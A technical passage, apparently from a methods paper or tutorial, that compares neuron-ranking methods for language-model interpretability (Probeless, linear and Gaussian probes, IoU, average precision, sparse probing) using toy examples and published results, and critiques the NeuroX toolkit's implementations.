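Antverg and Belinkov define only the overall score. The per-class score comes from the NeuroX code, which adds up only the pairs that include the chosen class. For verbs, it adds the noun–verb and verb–determiner columns of the table above, which gives 2.4 for n2, 2.2 for n4, 2.0 for n1 and 1.6 for n3.

One function in the toolkit computes the overall ranking by adding up these per-class scores. This counts every pair of classes twice, once for each class, which doubles the totals but doesn't change the order. The ranking functions return the order of the neurons but not their scores, so a user would see that n4 ranks ahead of n1 for verbs, but not how small the difference is.

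Fan and colleagues give a different formula under the same name. They score a neuron for a concept by its average over the concept's tokens minus its average over all other tokens:

R = μ(class) − μ(rest)

The table shows both scores for each class, with all classes equally common.

| Neuron | Noun: pairs | Noun: minus rest | Verb: pairs | Verb: minus rest | Determiner: pairs | Determiner: minus rest |
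|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| n2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| n3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| n4 | 1.1 | −0.55 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.55 |

The printed formula has no absolute value, so it finds only neurons that are high for a class. Determiners are never higher than the other classes in the toy data, and sorting their scores from highest to lowest gives n4, n1, n3, n2, the exact reverse of the pairwise ranking. With absolute values, the determiner ranking is n2, n3, n1, n4 under both formulas, and the noun rankings also agree.

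The verb rankings still differ. The pairwise formula puts n2 first, followed by n4, n1 and n3, while the absolute difference from the rest puts n2 last (0), after n4 (1.1), n1 (1.0) and n3 (0.8).

### When the two scores agree

The triangle inequality explains the pattern. Suppose there are K equally common classes and the chosen class c has an average of μ_c on some neuron. The average of the rest is then the plain average of the other K − 1 class averages, so

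(K − 1) × (μ_c − μ_rest) = Σ (μ_c − μ_j)

where j runs over the other classes. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

(K − 1) × |μ_c − μ_rest| ≤ Σ |μ_c − μ_j|

The right-hand side is the pairwise score. The two sides are equal when no two of the differences have opposite signs, that is, when the class has the highest or lowest average on the neuron, possibly tied with others. The pairwise score is then K − 1 times the absolute difference from the rest. In the toy data K − 1 is 2, and the table shows this ratio everywhere except for verbs on n2.

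When a class's average lies between those of other classes, its differences from them at least partly cancel in the difference from the rest. Let A be the sum of its distances to the classes above it and B the sum of its distances to the classes below. The pairwise score is A + B, while the difference from the rest, multiplied by K − 1, is |A − B|. For verbs on n2, A and B are both 1.2, so the pairwise score is 2.4 and the difference from the rest is 0.

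With 20 tags and no ties, only two tags can be at the ends of a neuron's scale, so the two formulas will rarely agree exactly on real data. They may still differ only slightly near the top of a list, since a neuron that sets one tag far apart from the rest usually has that tag at an end.

For verbs, the pairwise order is easier to defend, because n2 identifies them about as well as n4 does. But under both the sum of distances and the difference from the rest, a large distance from one class can make up for no distance from another. Neuron n1 scores close to n4 for verbs under both formulas, even though verbs and determiners have the same average on it. If its noun average were 2.3 instead of 2.0, it would overtake n4 under both. Using the smallest distance instead of the sum, as one could with the weights of a linear probe, gives n2 a score of 1.2, n4 a score of 1.1 and the other two neurons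 zero.

The formulas differ more when class sizes are unequal. The pairwise score uses each class average once, regardless of how many tokens the class has, but the average of the rest is taken over tokens. Suppose nouns are three times as common as determiners and the activations within each class stay the same. For verbs, the absolute differences from the rest become 1.5 for n1, 1.1 for n4, 0.6 for n2 and 0.4 for n3. The noun neuron n1 now ranks first for verbs only because the corpus has more nouns. In Fan and colleagues' part-of-speech data, singular nouns have about 33 times as many tokens as plural proper names, so they count about 33 times as much in the average of the rest for any third tag.

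### From mean differences to linear weights

Under some conditions, a linear probe gives the same per-class rankings as the absolute difference from the rest. Suppose the classes are equally common, every neuron is normally distributed within each class with the same standard deviation σ, and the neurons are uncorrelated within each class. Apart from a constant, the log of the probability density of class c at a token with activations z is

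−Σ_j (z_j − μ_cj)² / (2σ²)

where j runs over neurons and μ_cj is the average of neuron j in class c. Multiplying out each square gives a term in z_j² that is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax formula. What remains is z_j × μ_cj / σ², which depends on the activation, and −μ_cj² / (2σ²), which doesn't. The ideal probe therefore has the weight already used for n2, μ_cj / σ², on each neuron j.

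Centring these weights, as a ridge penalty does, means subtracting the neuron's average weight over the classes:

w_cj = (μ_cj − m_j) / σ²

Here m_j is the average of the K class averages on neuron j. The average of the other K − 1 classes is (K × m_j − μ_cj) / (K − 1), and subtracting this from μ_cj gives

μ_cj − μ_rest,j = K / (K − 1) × (μ_cj − m_j)

So the weight equals the difference from the rest times (K − 1) / (K × σ²). That factor is the same for every neuron, so it can't change the ranking. In the toy data, the sizes of the centred verb weights are 8.1 for n4, 7.4 for n1, 5.9 for n3 and 0 for n2.

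The weights depend on how they are centred. Under the lasso convention, which makes each neuron's median weight zero, only n4 keeps a nonzero verb weight. The overall rankings can also differ. Probeless puts n2 first, but averaging the absolute centred weights over classes, as Antverg and Belinkov did with their probe's weights, would put n1 ahead of n2 here, because n2's zero weight for verbs lowers its average.

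A very strong ridge penalty leads to the same per-class ranking as the class averages, without the conditions on spread and correlation. It keeps all the weights so close to zero that every class has a predicted probability of about 1/K for every token, so the probe would predict badly. With these probabilities, each token of class c pushes that class's weight on neuron j by the neuron's activation times 1 − 1/K, and every other token pushes it by the activation times −1/K. With equal class sizes, these pushes add up to a multiple of μ_cj − m_j.

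With weaker penalties, correlation between neurons can make the probe and Probeless disagree sharply about a neuron's importance. Take two classes and two neurons, a and b. Within each class, both neurons have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The classes' averages differ by 1 on a and are equal on b, so Probeless gives b a score of zero. The difference between the ideal probe's weights for the two classes is 2.78 on a and −2.22 on b, so b looks nearly as important as a. Neuron b can't distinguish the classes by itself, but it varies along with a, so subtracting it removes some of the noise in a. Using both neurons instead of a alone raises accuracy from about 69% to about 80%. Neuron b belongs in the ranking if the analyst wants neurons that help a classifier, rather than neurons that differ between classes.

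Near-copies of a neuron cause a different kind of disagreement. Probeless scores each neuron independently, so ten copies of a good neuron would take ten places at the top. A linear probe would divide the weight among them or keep only one, depending on the penalty.

In practice, the rankings partially match. When Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from Probeless, a linear probe and the Gaussian probe, the lists from Probeless and the linear probe usually overlapped most. In one of Fan and colleagues' comparisons on BERT, Probeless shared 66% of its top neurons with elastic net and 55% with lasso, but no more than 29% with ridge. These were two-class probes, for which the centring convention doesn't change the order, so the low figure for ridge must have another cause, plausibly the division of weight among correlated neurons.

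### Dividing by the spread: z-normalization and Mean Select

Mean differences depend on the scale of the activations. Z-normalization puts neurons on a common scale, but it divides by the standard deviation over all tokens, which reflects the distances between classes as well as the spread within them.

In the toy data, every neuron has the same spread within each class, yet z-normalization changes the pairwise ranking for verbs. The overall standard deviations are about 0.99 for n1, 1.02 for n2, 0.81 for n3 and 0.60 for n4. Dividing by them turns the verb scores into 2.0, 2.3, 2.0 and 3.7, which moves n4 ahead of n2. Dividing by the standard deviation within classes would not have changed the order. An analyst who wants to correct only for scale should probably use the within-class standard deviation, averaged over the classes.

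Fan and colleagues propose another kind of scaling in Mean Select, which they present as a case study for their method of comparing rankings. They reason that a neuron that has learned a concept should be consistently high wherever the concept appears. The score is

R = (μ(class) − μ(rest)) / (max − min)

where the maximum and minimum are over the tokens of the class itself, not over the whole corpus. The numerator is their version of Probeless, so the denominator is the only difference between the two methods.

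Mean Select does not depend on scale, because multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten. It also favours neurons whose activations vary little within the class. Otherwise it has the same properties as the difference from the rest. Verbs still score zero on n2, and without an absolute value the formula still ranks neurons for determiners in the wrong order.

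The range is an unreliable measure of spread because it depends on only two tokens, the ones with the highest and lowest activations. With 1,000 verbs in the toy data, each neuron's range within the class would be about 1.9, and Mean Select would give n4 a score of 0.57 and n3 a score of 0.41. If a single verb had an activation of 3 on n4, n4's range would grow to about 2.9 and its score would fall to 0.38, below n3's, though its average would hardly change. Ranges also tend to grow with the number of tokens, so scores for a common tag and a rare one aren't comparable. The standard deviation would measure the same consistency but depend less on extreme tokens.

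### The Gaussian probe

Two classes can have the same average on a neuron and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a neuron averages zero for both determiners and nouns, but has a standard deviation of 0.1 for determiners and 1 for nouns. A rule that labels values between about −0.22 and 0.22 as determiners would be right about 90% of the time. Probeless gives this neuron a score of zero, and a linear probe can't use it by itself.

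The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues can use such differences because it models the whole distribution of each class. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to the tokens of each class v, with a list of averages μ_v and a covariance matrix Σ_v. The matrix contains the variance of every neuron and the covariance of every pair of neurons. The probe then applies Bayes' rule to a token's activations h:

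P(v | h) = P(v) × p(h | v) / Σ_v′ P(v′) × p(h | v′)

P(v) is the frequency of class v, and p(h | v) is the density of that class's normal distribution at h. This model is quadratic discriminant analysis. Each class has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two classes can be a curve, such as an ellipse or a parabola, while a linear probe's boundary is a straight line.

With normal distributions, one can get the distribution of a few neurons from the distribution of all of them by keeping only those few neurons' averages and the matching rows and columns of the covariance matrix. In the toy data, the verb distribution has averages of (0, 0, 0.8, 1.1) and variances of 0.09. For n2 and n4 alone, the averages are (0, 1.1) and the variances are still 0.09. Fitting a new model to those two neurons would give the same numbers, so one fit provides a probe for every subset, which makes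 the method practical for ranking.

A linear probe must be retrained for each subset of neurons. In the example with the correlated neurons a and b, the best weight on a is 2.78 when the probe also has b, but 1 when it has a alone, so deleting b from the trained probe would leave the wrong weight on a. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also suspected that ranking neurons by how well a subset predicts the class would be more robust than ranking by weights, which are sensitive to correlation, variance and regularization.

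Modeling each class as a distribution requires many parameters. For 768 neurons, each class needs 768 averages and 295,296 variances and covariances, or 296,064 numbers. When a class has fewer tokens than neurons, the covariance matrix estimated from its tokens alone is degenerate, so the density formula fails. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a Bayesian prior, a starting assumption that they combine with the data.

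In the NeuroX version, the prior has the side effect of shrinking each class's variance, especially for rare classes. With 768 neurons, the code multiplies each observed variance by N / (N + 1,540), where N is the number of tokens in the class. A class with 1,540 tokens keeps half its observed variance, and a class with 204 tokens keeps about 12%. The reduction remains even when the probe uses a single neuron, for which 204 tokens would be enough to estimate the variance well. The distributions of rare classes are therefore much too narrow, and the probe will be overconfident near their edges. This could affect which neurons it selects when some tags are far rarer than others.

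### Choosing neurons greedily

The Gaussian probe uses its predictions to rank neurons in the order it adds them, one at a time. It first tries every neuron alone and keeps the best. It then tries that neuron with each of the others, keeps the best pair, and continues in the same way.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues score a subset of neurons by its log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that the probe gives to the correct labels, on held-out data. NeuroX instead uses mutual information, which it calculates as the entropy of the labels minus the average negative log-likelihood. The entropy is the same for every subset, so the two measures rank subsets identically on the same data. The more important difference is that NeuroX uses the training data, so neurons that fit accidents of the training sample can look useful. This risk grows as the list gets longer.

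Choosing the first 50 of 768 neurons takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 subset evaluations. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) gives 37,893, which is the total for 51 neurons. For most classifiers, each evaluation would mean training a new probe. In an experiment on English number by Stańczak and colleagues, retraining a probe for every subset took several hours, while the Gaussian probe took minutes or seconds. The NeuroX documentation still advises asking for fewer than 400 neurons, since the matrix in each evaluation grows with the list.

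In the toy data, greedy selection starts with n2, which alone classifies about 97% of tokens correctly. It adds n4 next because n4 separates verbs from both other classes, and n2 makes its mistakes at those two boundaries. Together they reach about 99.6%. Adding n1 or n3 instead would have helped at only one of the boundaries and reached about 98.5%. Probeless ranks n4 last overall because it scores each neuron by its own differences between classes, not by what the neuron adds to those already chosen.

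Greedy selection can also miss the best combination. The best pair in the toy data is n1 and n3, which has about 99.7% accuracy and makes about a third fewer errors than n2 and n4. But n1 and n3 are each poor at telling all three classes apart, so neither is chosen first, and the procedure never removes a neuron it has chosen. Checking every subset would avoid this, but 768 neurons have 2^768 subsets, which is too many to check.

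A low place in a greedy ranking therefore doesn't show that a neuron lacks information about the classes. An exact copy of n2 would fall far down the list because it adds nothing once n2 has been selected, whereas under Probeless it would tie with n2.

### The middle class and the lack of per-class rankings

The Gaussian probe can easily identify verbs from n2 because each class has its own distribution, and the verb distribution is highest around zero, where the other two are low. But the greedy list ranks neurons for the whole property set, so n2's first place doesn't show which class it helps identify.

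To get a list of neurons for verbs, an analyst has to relabel the data as "verb" and "other" and run the selection again. Finding the top 50 neurons for each of 20 tags takes 20 fits and 20 × 37,175 = 743,500 evaluations. Fan and colleagues ran the Gaussian probe in this two-class form.

The model also fits the relabelled problem less well. On n2, the "other" tokens form two groups, nouns around 1.2 and determiners around −1.2, with almost nothing in between. A single normal distribution for both has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.24, so its density is highest where there are almost none of these tokens. When verbs make up a third of the data, this probe labels a token a verb only if n2 is between about −0.37 and 0.37. It misses about 21% of verbs, and its accuracy is about 93%, compared with about 97% for the three-class probe when its answers are reduced to verb or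 not verb.

This is still far better than the 67% that a two-class linear probe reaches on the same neuron. The Gaussian probe can use the narrow spread of verbs even though the two averages are equal. Its greedy list for verbs would start with n4 and then add n2, which ranks last by difference from the rest.

### What the probe found in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to attributes such as tense, number, gender and case in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT, which has 768 neurons, with fastText, an older system that gives each word form the same 300 numbers in every context. They excluded attribute values that had fewer than 100 different words in any part of the data. They fitted the distributions on training data, used separate validation data to choose 50 neurons, and measured the results on test data.

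Their main measure was normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about an attribute that the chosen neurons remove. Suppose singular and plural are equally common, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the probe gives the correct value a probability of 0.8 for every token, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, and the score is 0.68.

They found that a small part of the representation usually gave most of the information that the probe could find. On average, this took about 35 neurons in BERT and 10 in fastText, and further neurons added little. For English, two BERT neurons largely separated present from past tense. Accuracy with 50 neurons was about the same as with the full representation.

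With two neurons, fastText had an average score of 0.306, about twice that of BERT. With 50 neurons, the gap had shrunk to 0.053. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates this information in fewer neurons, while BERT spreads it out more. However, BERT was ahead with two neurons in the Indic languages, and with 50 neurons it was ahead on animacy, gender and number.

Part of the contrast comes from the sizes of the representations. Ten of 300 neurons is 3.3%, and 35 of 768 is 4.6%, so the proportions differ much less than the counts. The counts measure how many neurons are enough to predict an attribute, not how many carry information about it, since greedy selection skips neurons that repeat information from those already selected. The BERT counts cover only its last layer.

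### Where the normality assumption fails

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that real activations are unlikely to be normally distributed. In their Portuguese example, two fastText dimensions are informative about number but don't follow a joint normal distribution. They found this pair with a model that mixes a normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. The Gaussian probe didn't favour the pair.

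The failure biases the ranking towards neurons whose activations fit a normal distribution. A neuron can clearly encode a class and still not rank near the top because its activations fit that distribution badly. Antverg and Belinkov make the same point about any ranking that depends on how well a particular probe performs.

A second sign of trouble is that, in plots for grammatical case in five languages, the estimated mutual information rose for a while and then fell as neurons were added. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true mutual information, because one can always ignore the new neuron. Confident mistakes can cause the fall. A token whose correct label gets a probability of 0.001 adds a penalty of about 10 bits, as much as 31 tokens whose correct labels get 0.8. In a badly fitting model, each extra neuron can make the probabilities more extreme without making them more accurate.

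Torroba Hennigen and colleagues handled this by reporting, for each number of neurons, the best estimate reached up to that point. This is a reasonable lower bound on the information, but it doesn't correct the order of the neurons. They also kept selecting neurons up to 50, even when the log-likelihood was falling, because some later neurons still improved accuracy. The later part of such a list consists of the neurons that lower the estimate least, so it is weaker evidence than the beginning.

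Stańczak and colleagues kept the greedy selection but dropped the normality assumption. They train one linear classifier on many random subsets of neurons, setting the others to zero each time, so that the same weights work acceptably for any subset. In tests on 29 combinations of language and attribute, this generally gave higher estimates of mutual information than the Gaussian probe. The Gaussian probe was still more accurate except when the subsets were large, according to the supplement to *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), an earlier version of the paper. Like the Gaussian probe, the newer probe ranks neurons for an attribute as a whole, so ranking them for one value requires a separate two-class run.

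## Methods that accept only one concept at a time

The Gaussian probe can learn from all the classes together, although it needs extra runs to rank neurons for each class. IoU and average precision can only score a neuron against one yes-or-no concept at a time, which they do by sorting and counting, without training a classifier. An analyst with 20 part-of-speech tags has to treat them as 20 concepts, then decide how to compare and combine the 20 ranked lists of neurons.

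### IoU

IoU came to neuron analysis from computer vision. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, define a concept as a function that returns 1 for every input that belongs to the concept and 0 for every other input. They turn a neuron's activations into 1s and 0s as well, by choosing a threshold and writing 1 wherever the activation exceeds it. Each of these lists is a mask, and the score compares the two:

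IoU = (tokens with a 1 in both masks) / (tokens with a 1 in at least one mask)

Suppose a neuron is active on 50 tokens, a class has 100 tokens, and 40 tokens are in both groups. The union contains 50 + 100 − 40 = 110 tokens, so the IoU is 40/110, or about 0.36.

A list of labels such as "noun, verb, determiner" can't serve as a mask because it doesn't specify which tokens belong. Numbering the labels 0, 1 and 2 doesn't help, since the formula can only count a token as in or out. Probeless and linear probes handle all classes at once using the same activations, so the activations don't cause this limit. But thresholding them does lose information. A mask carries at most one bit per token, and identifying one of three equally common classes takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Even a score that accepted three labels couldn't recover all three classes from a mask of n2, although n2's activations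 alone are nearly enough.

Mu and Andreas get a richer set of concepts by combining simple ones with AND, OR and NOT. In an image model, the best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, reached 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. In the toy data, "noun OR verb" describes n3 almost perfectly, with an IoU of 0.99 at a threshold of 0. But each formula still produces a single mask. If the tags are mutually exclusive, every formula picks out some subset of them, and 20 tags have 2^20 subsets, more than a million. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) continues this line of work and still compares a binary activation matrix with a binary label matrix.

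Mu and Andreas start from a neuron and look for the concept that fits it best. Fan and colleagues reverse the search, fixing the concept and ranking the neurons. The ranking becomes very simple if every neuron has its threshold at the same percentile. Suppose each neuron is active on a share a of the tokens, the class covers a share c, and a share s is in both. Then

IoU = s / (a + c − s)

Since a and c are the same for every neuron, only s can change the order. Ranking by IoU is therefore the same as ranking by how many of each neuron's most active tokens belong to the class.

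This no longer holds with a fixed threshold, because some neurons are then active far more often than others. For images, Mu and Andreas used a percentile threshold, which made each neuron active on 0.5% of the inputs. For a language model whose activations were never negative, they used a threshold of 0 and kept only the neurons that were active on at least 5% of 10,000 examples.

### Average precision

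Average precision avoids the choice of a threshold by using all of them. One sorts the tokens from highest to lowest activation and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of the tokens so far that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's tokens found so far. The documentation page for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* gives this formula:

AP = Σ P_i × (R_i − R_{i−1})

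The index i runs over the thresholds from highest to lowest, and P_i and R_i are the precision and recall at threshold i. In the page's example, four items have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1, and the first and third are members of the class. Precision is 1 at the first member and 2/3 at the second. Each member adds 1/2 to recall, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

This calculation also needs a yes-or-no label for every token. Neuron n2 sorts the toy data into nouns, then verbs, then determiners, but whether that is a good order depends on which class the analyst is looking for.

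The table gives both scores for each class. The IoU thresholds make each neuron active on a third of the tokens.

| Neuron | Noun: IoU | Noun: AP | Verb: IoU | Verb: AP | Determiner: IoU | Determiner: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| n2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| n3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| n4 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

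A neuron that produced random noise would have an IoU of about 0.20 and an average precision of about 0.33 for every class. For determiners, all four neurons do worse than noise. Neurons n2 and n3 can each separate determiners from the rest with more than 98% accuracy, but determiners have the lowest activations on both, which gives the lowest possible average precision. Scoring each neuron a second time with its activations multiplied by −1, and keeping the higher result, fixes this and raises the determiner score to 1.00 for both n2 and n3.

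Changing the sign doesn't help with verbs on n2, because verbs are in the middle in both directions. Their average precision stays at 0.31, so a ranking for verbs would place n2 below a neuron of pure noise. IoU with one threshold can't exceed about 0.48, since a mask that includes the verbs must also include the nouns.

A mask with two thresholds solves the problem. If n2 counts as active only between −0.6 and 0.6, its IoU for verbs is 0.91, the same as n4's. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes IoU over such ranges. Two free thresholds make it easier to find a range that fits the sample by chance, so the analyst should choose the range on one part of the data and calculate the score on another.

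### NeuroX's IoU module

NeuroX cites Mu and Andreas for its IoU module, but the module calculates average precision instead of forming a mask and calculating IoU. Its code sets all activations between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero, passes each neuron's column to scikit-learn's average-precision function, and sorts the neurons by the result.

The module's documentation says that a neuron below 0.05 "is ignored for ranking purposes", but the code keeps tokens with small activations in the calculation as zeros, above every token with a negative activation. The code also keeps the sign of the activations, so it has the problem with determiners described above. It writes the zeros into the user's own array, so any method the user later runs on that array will use the altered values.

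The result with three labels depends on scikit-learn, whose current function accepts them but expects a table of scores with one column per class. In the documentation's three-label example, every item has three scores, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* shows that the function turns the labels into one yes-or-no column per class and compares each with its own column of scores. The function therefore does one-versus-rest internally.

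NeuroX supplies only one column of scores for each neuron. The helper function that scikit-learn calls next requires a table of scores, as shown in Debian's *_base.py*, the Linux distribution's archived copy of the code, so a single column should cause an error. Older releases would have stopped sooner, since an earlier version of the documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.average_precision_score*, restricts the function to binary and multi-label tasks. Either way, the user should get an error message, which is better than a meaningless ranking.

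The module works with two labels, but it treats the label numbered 1 as the concept. An analyst who has relabeled the data as "noun" and "OTHER" should check which label is numbered 1, because if it is "OTHER", the module will rank neurons for everything except nouns.

The analyst can also get all the per-class scores from one call to scikit-learn by repeating the neuron's column once for each class and setting the function not to average the results. For n2 this would return 1.00, 0.31 and 0.19, the same values as three separate runs.

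### Comparing scores between classes

One-versus-rest takes little computing time with these scores. For 20 tags and 768 neurons, the analyst calculates 15,360 scores, none of which requires training. The difficulty is in comparing the results afterwards.

For IoU, the highest possible score depends on the size of the class. The intersection of two groups can't be larger than the smaller group, and their union can't be smaller than the larger group. So if a neuron is active on a share a of the tokens and the class covers a share c,

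IoU ≤ min(a, c) / max(a, c)

A neuron that is active on 5% of the tokens can score at most 0.5 for a class that covers 10% of them and 0.17 for a class that covers 30%. A score of 0.17 would therefore be the highest possible for the larger class but poor for the smaller one. In Fan and colleagues' part-of-speech data, singular nouns make up about 17% of the tokens and plural proper names about 0.5%, so the same neuron could score at most 0.30 for singular nouns and 0.10 for plural proper names.

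This limit doesn't affect the order of neurons within one class if they all have the same percentile threshold. It matters more for the original use of IoU, where the analyst fixes the neuron and compares concepts. The search then favours concepts about as common as the neuron's active tokens, whether or not they describe the neuron best.

Average precision can reach 1 for every class, but its chance level is the class's frequency, because the precision of a randomly ordered list is close to that frequency at every point. An average precision of 0.2 is therefore barely above chance for singular nouns but about 40 times chance for plural proper names.

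Some of this is easy to correct. One can divide each IoU by its limit, or rescale average precision to (AP − c) / (1 − c), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect neuron. On that scale, the score of 0.2 becomes 0.04 for singular nouns and 0.20 for plural proper names. Another option is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which has a chance level of 0.5 for every class. AUC is the probability that a random member of the class has a higher activation than a random non-member.

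None of these corrections changes the make-up of "the rest." According to scikit-learn's notes on AUC, one-versus-rest scores are sensitive to class imbalance even when every class has the same weight in the average, because the imbalance changes the make-up of each "rest" group. The difference from the rest has the same weakness. On n3, the average precision for verbs is 0.50 when nouns and verbs are equally common, but 0.25 when nouns are three times as common.

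### Combining the lists into an overall ranking

Running a method separately for each class ranks the neurons for that class, but not for the whole property set. To get a single ranking, the analyst needs an additional rule, and the choice of rule can matter more than the scores. The table below uses average precision on the toy data, taking the better of the two signs for each neuron and class. Neurons with nearly equal scores share the average of their ranks.

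| Neuron | Noun | Verb | Determiner | Best rank | Mean rank | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| n2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.77 |
| n3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| n4 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.66 |

Before rounding, n2 scores slightly below n1 for nouns and slightly below n3 for determiners. Sorting neurons by their best rank therefore puts n2 last, because each of the others ranks first for some class. Sorting by mean rank ties n2 for last, and combining the top neuron from each list leaves it out. Only sorting by mean score correctly puts n2 first.

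Best rank and the union place at least one neuron for every class near the top, much like the overall ranking from a linear probe. Mean rank favours neurons that do fairly well everywhere, but it ignores the size of the differences. In the noun list, n2 is only 0.003 behind n1 and almost 0.5 ahead of n3, yet both gaps count as one rank. The mean score uses the sizes, but it only makes sense if the scores are comparable between classes. With real tags, one would have to rescale them first.

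### Choosing the negatives

A ranking for one concept also depends on the choice of negatives. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the data contain only people's names, a neuron for politicians will look the same as a neuron for anything political, such as the words "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, very few of them will be people, so a neuron for people in general will separate politicians from the negatives just as well.

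Using all other tokens in the corpus as negatives shows how often the neuron responds to something else. A balanced sample understates this for rare classes. Suppose a class has 200 tokens in a corpus of 40,000, and a neuron is active on 180 of them and on 1% of all other tokens, which is 398. Its IoU is 180/598, or 0.30. In a balanced sample with 200 negatives, the neuron would be active on only about 2 of the negatives, for an IoU of 180/202, or 0.89. In the sample, the neuron looks like a detector for the class, but more than two thirds of the tokens that activate it in the corpus are outside the class.

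Gurnee and colleagues found a real example while looking for neurons that respond to the titles of scientific papers. One neuron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 on the test data. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest were on section headings, which are rare enough that random negatives contain few of them.

The most specific test compares a class with one rival at a time. In the toy data, n3 has an average precision of 1.00 for verbs against determiners and 0.50 for verbs against nouns, so it separates verbs from determiners but not from nouns. Pairwise comparison also solves the problem of the class in the middle. On n2, verbs have higher values than determiners and lower values than nouns, so both scores are 1.00 if the sign is chosen separately for each comparison. Averaging over the two rivals gives about 1.00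 for n2 and n4 and 0.75 for n1 and n3.

The drawback is the number of comparisons, since 20 tags form 190 pairs. This is not a problem for scores that only need sorting. A method that trains a classifier for each pair would need more computation, and some pairs with rare tags would have very few tokens to train on.

### When one concept at a time is the better choice

Separate runs are useful when labels overlap. The word "cats" can count as "noun" in one run and "plural" in another, whereas a softmax probe would treat the two labels as mutually exclusive. Mu and Andreas worked with pairs of sentences and tested the Penn Treebank tags and the 2,000 most common words in the data. They defined separate concepts for the first and second sentence of each pair, so every example belonged to many concepts at once.

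*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, takes the same approach with trained probes. It saves time by fitting a linear probe for every feature in a single training run, but gives each probe its own yes-or-no loss, so a high probability for one feature doesn't lower the others. The loss corrects for class imbalance. Each probe's cut-off is chosen from 499 candidates as the one with the highest F1 on validation data.

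Single-concept methods also suit open-ended concepts, such as country names or the words on a list, which have no natural set of rival classes. Inventing a property set with categories such as "country", "city" and "other" would only add decisions that affect the ranking. Researchers have also used average precision to look for neurons tied to a particular language, one language at a time.

Separate runs also make sense when the analyst is studying only one class. The analyst can then choose negative examples that fit the question, such as singular nouns for a study of plurals, and doesn't need comparable scores across classes or an overall ranking. But separate runs discard the comparisons between tags that are needed to study how a model distinguishes all the parts of speech.

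### Sparse probing and sparse autoencoders

Many recent studies routinely split datasets into binary tasks. Gurnee and colleagues did so for sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the best single neuron for a concept. Their ten collections of features included parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. They converted every feature with several possible values into separate one-versus-all tasks, which gave more than 100 tasks. They tested seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

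They use precision and recall to judge whether a neuron matches the class. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the class, or to several unrelated things, while low recall with high precision suggests something narrower. One neuron they found while looking for passive verbs responded to all of them, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another, found while looking for verbs in general, responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. A softmax probe on a fixed set of tags would be less suited to finding these mismatches, because "verb" and "passive verb" overlap.

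Sparse probing has to choose which neurons to try, and the usual shortcut has the same problem with the class in the middle. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first keep the neurons whose average values differ most between tokens inside and outside the class. For verbs in the toy data, a filter that kept two neurons would keep n4 and n1 and remove n2, whose difference is zero. But a linear classifier can use n2 if it is combined with a suitable neuron. Subtracting 1.2 times n1 from n2 gives averages of −1.2 for nouns, 0 for verbs and −1.2 for determiners, and a single cut-off classifies about 90% of tokens correctly as verb or not. Mutual information, another scoring rule that the paper lists, would keep n2 because a value near zero makes a verb much more likely.

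The same filter is common in tests of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each of these numbers, called latents, corresponds to one recognizable concept. Latents are never negative in the standard design, so a class is less likely to be in the middle, but one still could be if a latent responded weakly to it and strongly to another class.

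In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) derive 35 one-versus-all tasks from five datasets, with classes such as professions, languages and news topics. They average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text because the labels apply to whole texts. They then select the latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples and train a logistic regression on them. They draw subsets of at most five classes from each dataset, which keeps the share of positive examples at 0.2 or more.

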